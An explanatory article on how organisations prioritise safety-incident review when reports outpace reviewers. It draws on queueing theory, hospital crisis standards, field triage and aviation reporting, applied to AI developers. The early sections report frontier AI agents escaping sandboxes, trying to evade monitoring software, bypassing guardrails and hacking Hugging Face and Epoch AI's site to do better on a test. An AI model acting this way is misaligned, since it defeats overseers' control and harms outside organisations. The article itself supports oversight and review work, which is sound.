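# Prioritising safety incident response when incidents exceed review capacity

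## When incidents arrive faster than they can be reviewed

Organisations that do dangerous or complicated work, such as hospitals, airlines, software companies, drug regulators and companies that build large AI models, usually employ people to investigate what goes wrong. Most of the time these people keep up, but sometimes reports arrive faster than anyone can read them. Someone then has to decide which to examine first, how long the others can wait, and which to leave unexamined. Prioritising incident response means making those decisions, preferably by rules the organisation set before the reports arrived.

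The vocabulary differs from field to field. A caretaker who looks after a block of flats is enough to fix it.

An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety or security limit, such as a pan fire that blackens a kitchen wall. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as a pan that boiled dry on a lit hob before the tenant came home and turned off the gas. A flag is an unconfirmed signal, from a machine or a person, that something may be an incident. A smoke alarm going off is a flag, though the cause is often burnt toast. A case is one flag, or a group of related flags, that someone has opened for review. If three alarms on the same landing go off within two minutes, the caretaker writes one entry in the logbook, because one visit will deal with all three.

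Severity is how bad the actual or possible harm is. A fire in the only stairwell is more severe than a scorched worktop. Priority is a case's place in the order of work, and it depends on urgency and effort as well as severity. If a caretaker hears at the same moment about a dead smoke alarm in an empty flat and a smouldering litter bin in the yard, the bin comes first, even though the dead alarm could one day lead to a death. The fire in the bin is getting worse and takes a minute to put out with a bucket of water, while nobody will sleep in the flat until Friday.

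Triage is sorting cases by how much is lost if they wait, before investigating any of them fully. For example, a caretaker with six alarms sounding might look into each flat for five seconds before deciding which to deal with first. Containment is stopping an incident from continuing or spreading, whether or not anyone knows the cause. If the hallway smells of gas, the caretaker contains the incident by turning off the gas at the main before looking for the leak.

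Two of these terms are hard to judge in practice. One is severity, on which even experts can disagree. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read reports of ten AI incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, following the same written instructions. Their agreement scored 0.31, usually labelled "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample was very small and the reports were sometimes incomplete, but tired staff in the second week of a crisis are unlikely to agree more than these reviewers did.

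The other is the line between an incident and a near miss. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly do so. If an AI agent (a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself) breaks out of its test environment and harms nobody, the event is at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Under the definition above it is an incident, because the agent broke a security limit. Anyone comparing totals from two organisations first has to check where each draws this line.

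### The reported load at AI developers

The problem became public for AI developers on 26 September 2026, when the news site Axios published *Scoop*. In it, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' most advanced models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". The article gives examples of models bypassing guardrails, setting up message boards, escaping sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test models), hijacking websites, prompting themselves and trying to get round the software that monitors them. Some of this happened in internal testing and some in the real world, and the total could still grow well beyond tens of thousands.

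The count comes from people whom Mills does not name, and it includes both successful and unsuccessful attempts. A fair part of it would therefore be near misses under the definitions above, and some may be flags that nobody has confirmed yet. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a developer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Mills's sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the events so far. "Tens of thousands of incidents" is therefore a much better measure of how much there is to review than of how much damage was done.

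The reading load does seem real, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company's ongoing review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models. Some of the events under review were also serious. Hundreds of cooperating agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, to do better on a cybersecurity test, and Altman called the attack the most severe event OpenAI had seen. A reviewer who opens events in the order they arrived may read many harmless test runs before reaching one like that.

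Mills explains that even careful companies can have so many incidents because the expected number is the number of runs times the share that go wrong, and Anthropic and its competitors conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. For example, the system card that Anthropic published to describe the testing of Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test. These were adversarial experiments in which the task had no solution inside the sandbox, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

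At a rate of 1.5%, 300,000 runs would yield 4,500 incidents, too few to account for the total, while a million runs would yield 15,000. To get even 10,000 incidents from 300,000 runs, about one run in thirty would have to go wrong. So either the companies made many more than 300,000 runs, or the total combines several kinds of misbehaviour, each with its own small rate. For example, ten kinds that each occur in 0.5% of runs would give 15,000 incidents from 300,000 runs. The published facts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and both could be.

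How broadly a team defines an incident affects its caseload at least as much as the number of runs does. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found three such break-ins after reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. Sandbox-escape attempts in the Opus 5.5 test were about 700 times as frequent. The models and tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a team that opens a case for every attempt will have many more to review than one that opens cases only for break-ins.

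The number of flags grows with the number of runs, which a developer can double by buying more computing time, but to add review hours it has to find and train competent reviewers. If a developer halves its models' failure rate and makes four times as many runs, its reviewers have twice as much to read, even though the models are safer per run.

### What the public counts can and cannot tell

Outsiders can check only public counts, which are a poor guide to the incident load inside a company. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of publicly reported AI harms, had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026, but that is an identification number and may not equal the number of entries. Incident 1828 concerns a safety test. In late October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated Epoch AI staff. Epoch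 AI's report describes three events, which are listed under one number in the database, although another editor might reasonably have assigned three.

The rate at which incidents receive identification numbers also depends on the editors. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new numbers between the beginning of May and the end of July 2026, and warned against reading the clusters among them as a measure of how often harms occur. The batch includes many entries about Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and went back through the local press. Some of the events are years old. The yearly totals have the same weakness, but they rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

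The OECD's monitor produces much larger figures because software collects its entries. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards combined when its newest entries were dated 27 November 2026. The hazards include items no incident team would open a case for, such as a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs.

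The rate of growth is hard to determine from these totals. The earlier listing in OECD's *AIM*, whose newest entries were dated 14 September, had a total of about 17,629. The difference between that and the later total is equivalent to roughly 24 additions a day. The methodology page gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. Another page on the site, OECD (2025), had a newest entry dated 16 September and a total of about 17,048, lower than the figure two days earlier, with no reason given. The OECD is also reclassifying its older entries, which may account for some of the changes in the totals.

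These numbers are all totals, so someone running a review team can't tell from them whether the team can cope. That depends on how many hours of work arrive each day and how many hours of review are available.

### Why queues get long so suddenly

An invented team, which later sections also use as an example, has twelve reviewers who each review cases for six hours a day. Its review capacity, the hours of competent review available per day, is therefore 72. On a normal day 60 cases arrive, and each takes an average of one hour to review.

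Utilisation is the hours of work arriving divided by the hours available. For this team it is 60 divided by 72, or 83%. A manager who looked only at that figure might think the team had people to spare.

The number of cases in the queue and the time they spend there are linked by Little's law, which bears the name of John Little, who proved it in 1961. It states that

$$L = \lambda W$$

where $L$ is the average number of cases waiting, $\lambda$ (lambda) is the average number arriving per day, and $W$ is the average wait in days. If 60 cases arrive daily and the log shows 30 waiting on average, the average wait is half a day. The proof idea is just counting the same thing in two ways. Over a long period of $T$ days, someone who counts the queue every day and adds up the results gets $L \times T$ case-days of waiting. Someone who asks each case how long it waited gets $\lambda T$ cases times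 $W$ days each. Both have added up the same waiting, so the two sums are equal.

Little's law holds regardless of how bunched the arrivals are or what order the team works in, as long as the queue does not grow indefinitely. It can therefore be used to check a team's reported wait time. A team with 600 cases waiting and 60 arriving a day has an average wait of ten days, even if its dashboard shows a shorter one.

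Little's law does not tell anyone how long the queue will be. That depends on utilisation, and the dependence is steep. In the standard textbook model, where cases arrive at random and vary a good deal in length, the average wait for a single reviewer is

$$W = s \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $s$ is the average time per case and $\rho$ (rho) is utilisation. As $\rho$ approaches one, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Several reviewers who share one queue do far better than one reviewer alone, since a long case holds up only one of them, but the curve bends the same way. The table gives both, for cases of one hour on average and with waits in working hours.

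| Utilisation | Cases a day for the team of twelve | Average wait, one reviewer alone | Average wait, twelve reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 1 hour | under a minute |
| 83% | 60 | 5 hours | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 65 | 9 hours | 32 minutes |
| 95% | 68 | 19 hours | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| 99% | 71 | 99 hours | 8 hours |

When cases rise from 60 to 71 a day, an increase of less than a fifth, the average wait grows from 13 minutes to more than a full working day.

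Waits lengthen as utilisation rises because reviewers can't save idle time for later. If they run out of cases on a quiet morning and a cluster arrives in the afternoon, they can work it off only with the capacity that ordinary arrivals leave free, which is a sixth of the total at 83% utilisation and a hundredth at 99%. Clusters that used to clear in an hour then last until the next one arrives. The table probably underestimates waits for an AI developer, because the model assumes that cases arrive at random, whereas one faulty test environment can set off hundreds of flags in a night.

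### Surge and lasting overload

The formula stops applying when utilisation is one or more, because the wait no longer settles at an average. The backlog (the review hours still needed to finish the cases that have arrived) grows for as long as utilisation stays that high. A manager's options depend on how long this lasts.

A surge is a period in which incoming cases need more review hours than the team has. If the surge is temporary, the team will have spare hours once it ends and can in principle finish every case. The order of work then determines which cases wait through the surge.

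In a lasting overload, no such spare hours come. If the invented team's arrivals settled permanently at 80 one-hour cases a day against its 72 hours, the backlog would grow by eight hours every day and by 2,920 hours in a year. This would happen in whatever order the team took the cases, because reordering them does not make them shorter. When cases differ in length, taking short ones first reduces the number waiting but leaves the long ones, so the hours of work remaining are the same. If the team always took the most severe cases first, those would get prompt attention, and the eight least severe cases each day would wait forever. In effect the team would have decided to discard them, perhaps without noticing. The backlog stops growing only if fewer cases arrive, each case takes less work, the team adds reviewers, or it openly decides to leave some cases unexamined.

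It is unclear from Mills's report which of these conditions the AI developers were in, because a total of tens of thousands could reflect either a single bad summer or a permanent rise in the number of runs.

### The running example

If a surge brings the invented team 240 cases a day for ten days instead of 60, still averaging one hour each, utilisation rises to 333%. The team finishes 72 hours of work each day and falls another 168 hours behind, so the backlog reaches 1,680 hours by the end of the tenth day.

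On the eleventh day arrivals drop back to 60, and to anyone watching the inflow the emergency is over. The team has 12 spare hours a day. Clearing 1,680 hours at 12 a day takes 140 days. In general,

$$\text{recovery days} = \text{surge days} \times \frac{\text{surge load} - \text{capacity}}{\text{capacity} - \text{normal load}}$$

which for this team is 10 × 168 ÷ 12. Every day of surge costs two weeks of recovery.

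Recovery takes much longer when the denominator of that fraction, the team's spare hours per day, is small. If the team had normally received 66 cases a day, its utilisation would have been 92%, which still looks manageable, but it would have had only six spare hours a day and needed 280 days to recover. At 72 cases a day, it would have had no spare hours and would never have recovered.

If the team works strictly in order of arrival, a case that comes in at the end of the tenth day waits a little over 23 days, because there are 1,680 hours of work ahead of it. Over the whole 150 days, from the start of the surge until the queue is empty, 10,800 cases arrive, or 72 a day on average, and the backlog averages 840. By Little's law, the average wait is therefore 840 divided by 72, or about 11.7 days. Of the 126,000 case-days of waiting, 117,600 fall in the 140-day recovery after the surge. The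 8,400 cases that arrive during the recovery are late because of the surge, even though arrivals have returned to their ordinary rate.

The example leaves out several things that would lengthen the recovery. Reviewers may fall ill or resign, some cases may need a second look, and some would take far longer than the hour or so assumed here, such as reconstructing how hundreds of agents broke into another company. If "tens of thousands" meant 20,000 cases, which is at the low end, and each took one hour, they would occupy this team for 278 days even if nothing else arrived.

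Moving a few serious cases to the front of the queue delays the others only slightly, and most of the difficulty is in identifying which cases to move. Suppose that 100 of the 2,400 surge cases are serious and that the team can recognise them on arrival. Reviewing those 100 first takes 100 hours, so it delays any other case by at most 1.4 days, in a queue where waits already run to three weeks.

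## Declaring a surge and ending it

A team departs from its ordinary rules when it moves serious cases to the front of the queue or gives minor ones less than a full review. In a surge it will depart from them whether or not it plans to. The invented team cannot fit 240 hours of work into 72, so some cases will get less than a full review, and if nobody decides which, twelve tired reviewers will each choose differently.

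American hospitals took much of their planning for this problem from the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body. Its guidance on "crisis standards of care" covers how to treat patients when there are not enough staff, beds or supplies for everyone. *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013) describes entering crisis mode as "a forced choice", because a hospital that carries on as usual will very likely see more deaths. The Institute wants hospitals to settle the rules beforehand, since people in a disaster are short of time and information and under great stress. Another reason to settle them early is that nobody knows before a surge whose cases will have to wait, so nobody has much reason to bend the rules.

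### Three levels of strain

The Institute divides care into conventional, contingency and crisis. In conventional care, a hospital uses its usual staff, rooms and supplies. In contingency care, it replaces some of these, but treatment works about as well. For example, a doctor might substitute one drug for another with the same effect. In crisis care, patients have a significantly higher risk of a bad outcome, and staff aim to do the best for patients as a group instead of for each one.

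The levels apply fairly easily to incident review. At the conventional level, the team's own reviewers give every case a full review. At the contingency level, every case still gets a full review, but reviewers work longer hours or colleagues from other teams help. At the crisis level, some cases get less than a full review. If the invented team borrowed six reviewers and all eighteen people reviewed for eight hours a day, it would have 144 hours a day, which is double its usual capacity but still 96 short of what the surge requires, so it would need crisis rules from the start.

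The boundary between contingency and crisis is less sharp in practice. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a review of how the hospital framework fared in the pandemic, notes that running out of ventilators is plainly a crisis, whereas staffing thins and dialysis sessions shorten gradually. A reviewer who skims each log a little faster as the queue grows may move from contingency to crisis without noticing. An organisation can reduce the ambiguity by writing down what a full review consists of.

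### Indicators and triggers

The Institute defines an indicator as a measurement or event that predicts a change in demand or resources, and a trigger as a point at which someone has to decide whether to work differently. For example, a rising number of emergency calls is an indicator, and "more than ten badly injured people" can be a trigger.

The Institute of Medicine illustrates how an ambulance agency can base its surge threshold on capacity. The agency staffs 15 vehicles, of which about a third are free at any moment. In a disaster, each of the five free ambulances can carry two patients, so the agency can move ten people at once and should activate its disaster plan if there are more. An agency with twice as many ambulances would need a higher threshold.

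Some triggers are scripted, so frontline staff act on them immediately with little analysis, while others need an expert to interpret the figures first. Scripted triggers are quicker but fit the circumstances less well. For example, a rule that hospitals activate their disaster plans whenever a tornado touches down would have suited Joplin, Missouri, but not Minneapolis, when one storm system produced tornadoes in both cities in 2011. The first devastated Joplin, and hospitals there rightly went straight to emergency measures. In Minneapolis, the tornado hit a neighbourhood and caused mostly minor injuries, and no hospital activated its disaster plan.

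The Institute recommends setting scripted triggers to over-respond if they fire rarely and delay could lead to deaths. Triggers that fire often need more careful tuning. It also recommends that a crisis trigger prompt people to make a plan before anyone rations anything. A hospital with no free ventilators should first find out how soon more can arrive and whether it can transfer patients. Likewise, a trigger for incident review should summon someone with authority rather than automatically close low-ranked cases.

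Google derives a similar limit for the site reliability engineers who keep its online services running. According to its *Being On-Call*, an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing a report and fixing the underlying bugs. An engineer can therefore handle at most two in a twelve-hour shift. If the load exceeds that for a sustained period, such as a quarter, managers are expected to reduce it.

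The six hours include follow-up, which a review team can easily forget to count. If each of the invented team's cases needed another half-hour of follow-up, 72 hours would cover only 48 cases, and an ordinary day of 60 would overload the team. A review team needs both a limit that guards against months of overwork, like Google's, and a trigger that works within minutes, as a hospital's may have to.

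### Four triggers for a review team

The invented team could track four figures. The thresholds below are illustrative, and another team would need to set its own based on its capacity and the harm a delay could cause.

One measure for declaring a surge is each day's utilisation. If ordinary arrivals vary randomly around 60 one-hour cases a day, about one day in eighteen will bring more than 72, so a trigger that fired on every such day would give about twenty false alarms a year. Requiring two such days in a row cuts that to about one a year. A second condition, a single day at one and a half times capacity, catches sudden surges a day sooner.

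Another measure is the age of the oldest case that nobody has looked at yet. The team could also count the cases not finished by their deadline, three days after arrival. The last measure is the projected clearance time, which is the backlog divided by the spare hours the team will have when arrivals return to normal.

The table shows when each trigger would fire if the team worked in order of arrival with no extra help. It also covers a much milder overload of 80 cases a day.

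| Trigger | At 240 cases a day | At 80 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving hours exceed 1.5 times available hours on one day, or exceed available hours two days running | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| Oldest unsorted case is more than one day old | Day 2 | Day 11 |
| Projected clearance time is more than 30 days | Day 3 | Day 46 |
| More than a tenth of the cases finished that day missed the three-day deadline | Day 5 | Day 31 |

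Missed deadlines are probably the figure managers see most often, but they warn of a surge late. The first missed deadline, on day 5, was for a case that arrived on day 2, when the queue was already growing by 168 hours a day.

Arriving hours give the earliest warning in both columns, but they don't show when a team has almost no slack. If normal arrivals had crept up to 70 a day, a backlog of 72 hours would take 36 days to clear. The projected clearance time would show this even though arrivals were still under capacity. However, the projection assumes that arrivals will return to normal. If 80 cases a day is the new normal, the 46 days in the table is far too long to wait to find out.

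Arrivals are also hard to count when a team finds its cases by searching old records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes Sam Altman on the "petabytes of agent activity logs" that OpenAI had to understand. A team in that position can keep arrivals below any threshold by searching more slowly. It should therefore include a rough estimate of the cases in its unsearched logs in its backlog.

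### Who declares, and what they record

The Institute asks hospitals to name in advance who hears about an indicator, who analyses it and who can act. Frontline staff follow fixed thresholds, while supervisors have some discretion, so a nursing supervisor or an emergency physician can declare a disaster for a whole hospital. An incident team could follow the same pattern. Whoever is on duty could declare the contingency level as soon as a trigger fires, and the head of incident review or a named deputy could declare a crisis.

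Neither should be responsible for the product schedule. A declaration takes engineers away from other work and may delay a release, so a manager whose success depends on the release date has a reason to wait one more day for better figures. In health care, ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a review by a US health department programme, cites anecdotal evidence that political and practical pressures also influenced whether states declared a crisis. Google deals with the conflict by giving its reliability engineers bargaining power. In extreme cases, which Google says are rare, they can "give back the pager", so that the developers of an unreliable system must answer its alarms themselves until it improves.

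The head of incident review also has an incentive to declare a surge, because crisis rules relax the deadlines by which others judge the team. The main safeguard against declaring one for that reason is a written record. It should give the time, the figures, the trigger, the level declared, the rules relaxed, the kinds of cases that will wait, the name of the person who decided and the date the declaration expires. If a trigger fires and that person decides not to declare a surge, the record should include the reason.

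Sometimes there will be a good reason not to declare a surge even though the criteria are met. In 2009 the World Health Organization held off declaring the H1N1 influenza outbreak a pandemic, although it met all the criteria, because the disease was not very severe. A review team might similarly hold off if 240 flags all came from one harmless fault in a test environment.

The Institute requires the process to be transparent, consistent, proportionate and accountable. In the 2009 guidance from the National Academies, consistency means applying the same standards to patients regardless of race, disability or ability to pay. For a review team, it would mean ranking a free user's report by the same rules as one from the largest customer. Proportionality means relaxing the rules only as far as the shortage requires, so a team that is 8 hours short should defer less than one that is 168 hours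 short.

### Too late, too early and never

Declaring late leaves serious cases unread. If the surge's 100 serious cases arrive evenly, 50 will have come in by the end of day 5. Reviewers working in order will have opened 360 of the 1,200 cases received, including about 15 of the serious ones, and the other 35 will still be in the queue. At the end of day 1, only about seven serious cases would be waiting.

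Deciding when to end a surge is harder. If a team ended its emergency measures on day 11, when arrivals return to normal, it would release the borrowed reviewers while most of the backlog remained. The Institute of Medicine warns that a fall in demand may be temporary, and advises against using scripted triggers to withdraw extra resources.

A safer rule is to require several conditions at once:

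- arriving hours have stayed below the team's ordinary capacity for seven days
- no unsorted case is more than one day old
- the team could clear the remaining backlog within 30 days at ordinary staffing
- every review that someone cut short or put off has an owner and a date

Without extra help, the invented team would not meet the second condition until day 145, so a ten-day surge would keep it under emergency rules for nearly five months. If it declared a surge at the end of day 1 and had 144 review hours a day from day 2, it would meet the first three conditions on day 22, even without shortening any reviews.

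Emergency rules can become permanent because recovery takes a long time or because people get used to them. Shorter reviews are less work, and after a few months new reviewers may never have done a full one. With an expiry date, someone has to reconsider whether the rules are still needed. Suppose each declaration lasts seven days. The one made at the end of day 1 expires at the end of day 8, in the middle of the surge, and the head of review renews it. By the end of day 15, arrivals have been normal for five days but 612 hours of work remain, so she ends the crisis level and keeps the borrowed reviewers. At the end of day 22 she can end the surge, provided the deferred reviews have owners and dates.

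An expiry date could conflict with the Institute's advice if all surge measures stopped automatically when someone forgot to renew them. The organisation can avoid this by setting an expiry date only on the permission to shorten reviews and keeping the extra reviewers until someone decides to release them. If the figures look the same after three or four renewals, the overload is probably lasting, and another week of emergency rules will not help. Ending a surge does not settle whether an AI developer should restart paused training, because that decision depends on its safeguards as well as its review queue.

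The evidence for expiry dates is indirect. ASPR TRACIE found that many state declarations from early 2020 included broad legal protections that may not have been warranted, at the time or later. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* recommends limiting emergency legal protection for health workers to a specific problem and period. Neither tested whether expiry dates lead to better decisions.

### What hospitals did with their plans

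The pandemic tested plans like these on a large scale, and the results were poor. According to The Joint Commission's *Crisis Standards of Care Lessons from COVID-19* (2022), most hospitals experienced crisis conditions during surges, and states and hospitals often improvised instead of following their existing plans. ASPR TRACIE counted nine states that declared crisis standards of care. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, the other 42 did not, although at least 39 of them had crisis conditions at some point. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* counts only Arizona and New Mexico, apparently because it includes only formal declarations that allowed rationing of intensive care.

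Some of the plans were vague about when to act. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) examined 31 state plans and found clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility in 16. Other plans had clear triggers, but statewide thresholds such as "no intensive care beds left" failed because some hospitals had passed them while others had not, or because staff found ways to make more beds.

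Many plans also prepared for the wrong shortage. For *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, Butler, Wong and colleagues (2020) interviewed 61 clinicians in April and May of that year. The clinicians' hospitals had written detailed procedures for rationing ventilators, but some ran short of nurses and dialysis equipment instead. With no declaration covering dialysis, doctors shortened sessions or delayed treatment on their own judgement. An incident team could make the same mistake by counting all its reviewers when it is only short of people who can read a particular kind of log.

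Official declarations did not necessarily change much. Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians for *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023) during the pandemic's second year, most of them in states that had declared a crisis. The clinicians reported that the declarations had little effect on their work. One in Idaho said that the hospital never activated its triage committee and that a free bed went to whoever arrived or phoned first.

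These interviews support the serious objection that writing a plan is a waste of time because staff will improvise anyway. Some of the improvisation was good, as when clinicians found ways to reduce services in small steps that kept the risk to patients low. The interviews also can't show whether patients would have done better if hospitals had followed their plans.

But improvisers often lacked information that the organisation had. In one case in *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a clinician was making decisions as if ventilators were scarce, unaware that the state had just delivered several to the hospital. Someone told the clinician in time. People who had to improvise also generally didn't want to be left to do it alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *Improving crisis standards of care* describes a meeting of 15 intensive care directors from New York City, who suggested, among other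 things, formal declarations and plans that were more practical and that more clinicians had helped to write.

The objection is strongest against a declaration that changes only the name of the situation. ASPR TRACIE could not tell what hospitals had gained by declaring a crisis without state support, other than public awareness of the crisis. For an incident team, a declaration is worth making if reviewers have more help or different instructions the next morning, and if they can see how many cases are waiting and how many people are available to read them.

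## Sorting reports before a person investigates

In a surge, reviewers don't have time to read every case in full to find the serious ones, and the number of cases waiting doesn't show which those are. So a person or a program has to make a first sort using very little information, spending seconds or minutes on each report.

Sorting cases uses up review time. At two minutes a case, sorting the 240 cases that reach the invented team on a surge day takes 8 hours, a ninth of the team's review capacity. At ten minutes a case, it takes 40 hours, more than half of that capacity.

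### How ambulance crews sort a crowd

Emergency medicine has the most worked-out version of a quick sort. Many American ambulance crews learned a method called START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) for accidents with more casualties than they can treat at once. The responder checks a few signs in a fixed order, ties a coloured tag to the patient and moves on without diagnosing anything. FPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, gives these steps:

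1. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag, for "minor".
2. If a patient is not breathing, the responder repositions the airway. A patient who then starts breathing gets a red tag, for "immediate", and one who doesn't gets a black tag, for "expectant".
3. A patient who takes more than 30 breaths a minute gets a red tag.
4. If there is no pulse at the wrist, and colour takes more than two seconds to return to skin that the responder has pressed, the responder controls any bleeding and ties on a red tag.
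5. Among the patients who remain, those who can't follow a simple command get a red tag, and those who can get a yellow one, for "delayed".

The colours mostly stand for how long a patient can wait. According to CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US government guide, a red patient needs care within minutes, or an hour at most. A yellow patient may have a life-threatening injury but is not expected to get much worse for several hours, and a green patient is unlikely to get worse for days. Black is for patients who will probably die given their injuries, the care available or both. They should still receive pain relief.

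Step 1 is fast but crude, because a responder simply calls out to a whole crowd and sees who walks over. According to EMS1, a trade site for ambulance crews, someone who can walk may still have a serious injury but is unlikely to die within the hour. Crews therefore have to sort the green patients again as soon as enough help arrives.

A newer method, SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport), keeps the quick checks but first sorts the whole crowd into an order of assessment. In the chart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, people who do not walk, wave or move purposefully are assessed first, followed by those who can wave or move purposefully, then those who can walk. The responder then controls heavy bleeding, opens airways and injects antidotes before giving anyone a category, as FPnotebook also notes. START also includes some quick treatment, but SALT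 makes it a separate step.

SALT also separates the dead from the expectant, and requires responders to judge whether each patient in danger is "likely to survive given current resources". That judgement may change when a second ambulance arrives, even if the patient's condition is the same, so the responder has to reassess.

The committee that designed SALT had little evidence that any existing method worked, so neither method is a proven standard for incident teams to copy. But treating before tagging makes sense for incidents too. If an AI agent is still running and someone can stop it in a minute, the sorter should stop it first and choose a category afterwards. Incident teams can just as easily borrow the practice of sorting low-ranked cases again once reviewers are free.

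START's greatest strength is that a patient's breathing and pulse show fairly directly whether the patient is dying. The comparison is weakest here, because a log of an AI agent's actions may have no such sign. A harmless exercise and a break-in may produce logs that look the same on a quick reading.

### Reading everything, analysing some of it

Aviation has a slower method that suits written reports better. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report unsafe events in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). They sent 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, give it a broad category and decide what happens to it next. They select only some reports for full analysis, in which an analyst codes the event in detail and may phone the person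 who reported it.

Reports that are not investigated further can still help reveal trends. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ASRS keeps basic data from every report but not the reporter's narrative. NASA (2017) lists those data as the month and year, time of day, location, aircraft make and model, type of event and type of reporter. NASA can use them to detect that one kind of event is becoming more common at one airport, even if no analyst has studied any of the reports in depth.

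If each reading took five minutes, reading all 408 daily reports twice would take 68 hours, almost the whole capacity of the hypothetical team. The readers also need to be experienced; NASA (2021) requires at least ten years in the field, for example as flight crew or in maintenance.

NASA finds a small number of urgent hazards through this effort. When a report describes one, such as a defective navigation aid, the analysts can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it. By the end of 2023 they had issued 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278. The rate has hardly changed since. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists 36 alerts and 8,846 reports for February 2026, or one for every 246.

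An AI developer couldn't adopt the five-day limit, because an agent that has escaped its test environment may still be running, whereas a pilot who writes to NASA has already landed. NASA also destroys the original reports to protect the people who wrote them, which would make it hard to check years later whether the analysts had set aside the wrong ones. An incident team doesn't have that reason to destroy its logs, and should keep the ones it sets aside.

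### When the reports themselves are poor

NASA's analysts can sort reports because the reports usually contain the information they need. The CyberTipline shows what happens when reports lack this information. US law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to this tipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs it and passes the reports to the police.

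Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) studied why the police found these reports so hard to deal with in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They interviewed 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society and spent three days at NCMEC. According to their summary, Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the police were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but the main problem was working out which ones to prioritise. An officer might have two reports, each about one person who uploaded one file. One leads nowhere and the other leads to a child who is still being abused, but nothing in either report shows which to investigate first.

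Some of the difficulty came from fields that platforms left blank on the report form. The form has a box for marking a file as a meme, meaning an illegal file that people share widely out of outrage or as a bad joke. If a platform left the box blank and nobody there had viewed the file, the police had to do an enormous amount of work to close a report they could not act on. In parts of the country, they also needed a warrant to open a file that the platform had not viewed, and platforms often didn't record whether anyone had viewed it. Executives were sometimes unwilling to assign engineers to make sure the fields were filled in properly.

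NCMEC could not easily demand better reports. A federal appeals court had held in 2016 that it counts as a governmental body or agent, so if it told platforms what to look for, their searches might become government searches, which generally need a warrant. It was therefore reluctant even to write down good practice. An AI developer does not face this legal constraint with its own staff, and can refuse to run a test whose logs lack the necessary fields.

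Delay made things worse. Platforms had to preserve reported material for only 90 days at the time, so they had often deleted the evidence by the time an officer followed up on a promising report. After its surge, the invented team's queue takes 140 days to clear. If the team deleted logs after 90 days and sorted badly, it could lose serious cases in the same way.

Some of this has since improved. AOC Safe Environment's *The CyberTipline* reports that within a hundred days of the study, Congress had dealt with one recommendation through the REPORT Act, which addressed the liability of cloud companies that serve NCMEC. This matters for sorting because legal restrictions on cloud services had kept NCMEC from using advanced machine-learning tools. Pfefferkorn (2024) counted several key improvements by the end of July that year in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. However,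 she was assessing the response to her own study after only three months, and changes in the law don't yet show that officers are choosing the right reports.

### Fields and duplicates

The people interviewed for the Stanford study said police could act on a report more easily if it identified the offender and the victim, gave their locations, included the file or chat itself and stated when the incident happened. It also helped if the platform explained what that time referred to, since an upload and its detection can be weeks apart. The table adapts these fields, and the ones NASA records, to reports about AI models.

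| Field | Why the sorter needs it |
|---|---|
| Time of the event, and what that time refers to | To see whether the event is recent and match it with other reports |
| Model, version and test environment | To group flags that may have one cause |
| Systems or people affected, and whether they are outside the organisation | To separate failed exercises from harm to others |
| Whether the activity has stopped | To contain it before doing anything else |
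| The full log, as well as any summary or score | To check the flag without asking for more material |
| Date when the evidence will be deleted | To review the case, or copy the log, before then |
| Whether a person has looked at it, and who | To avoid repeating work and know whom to phone |

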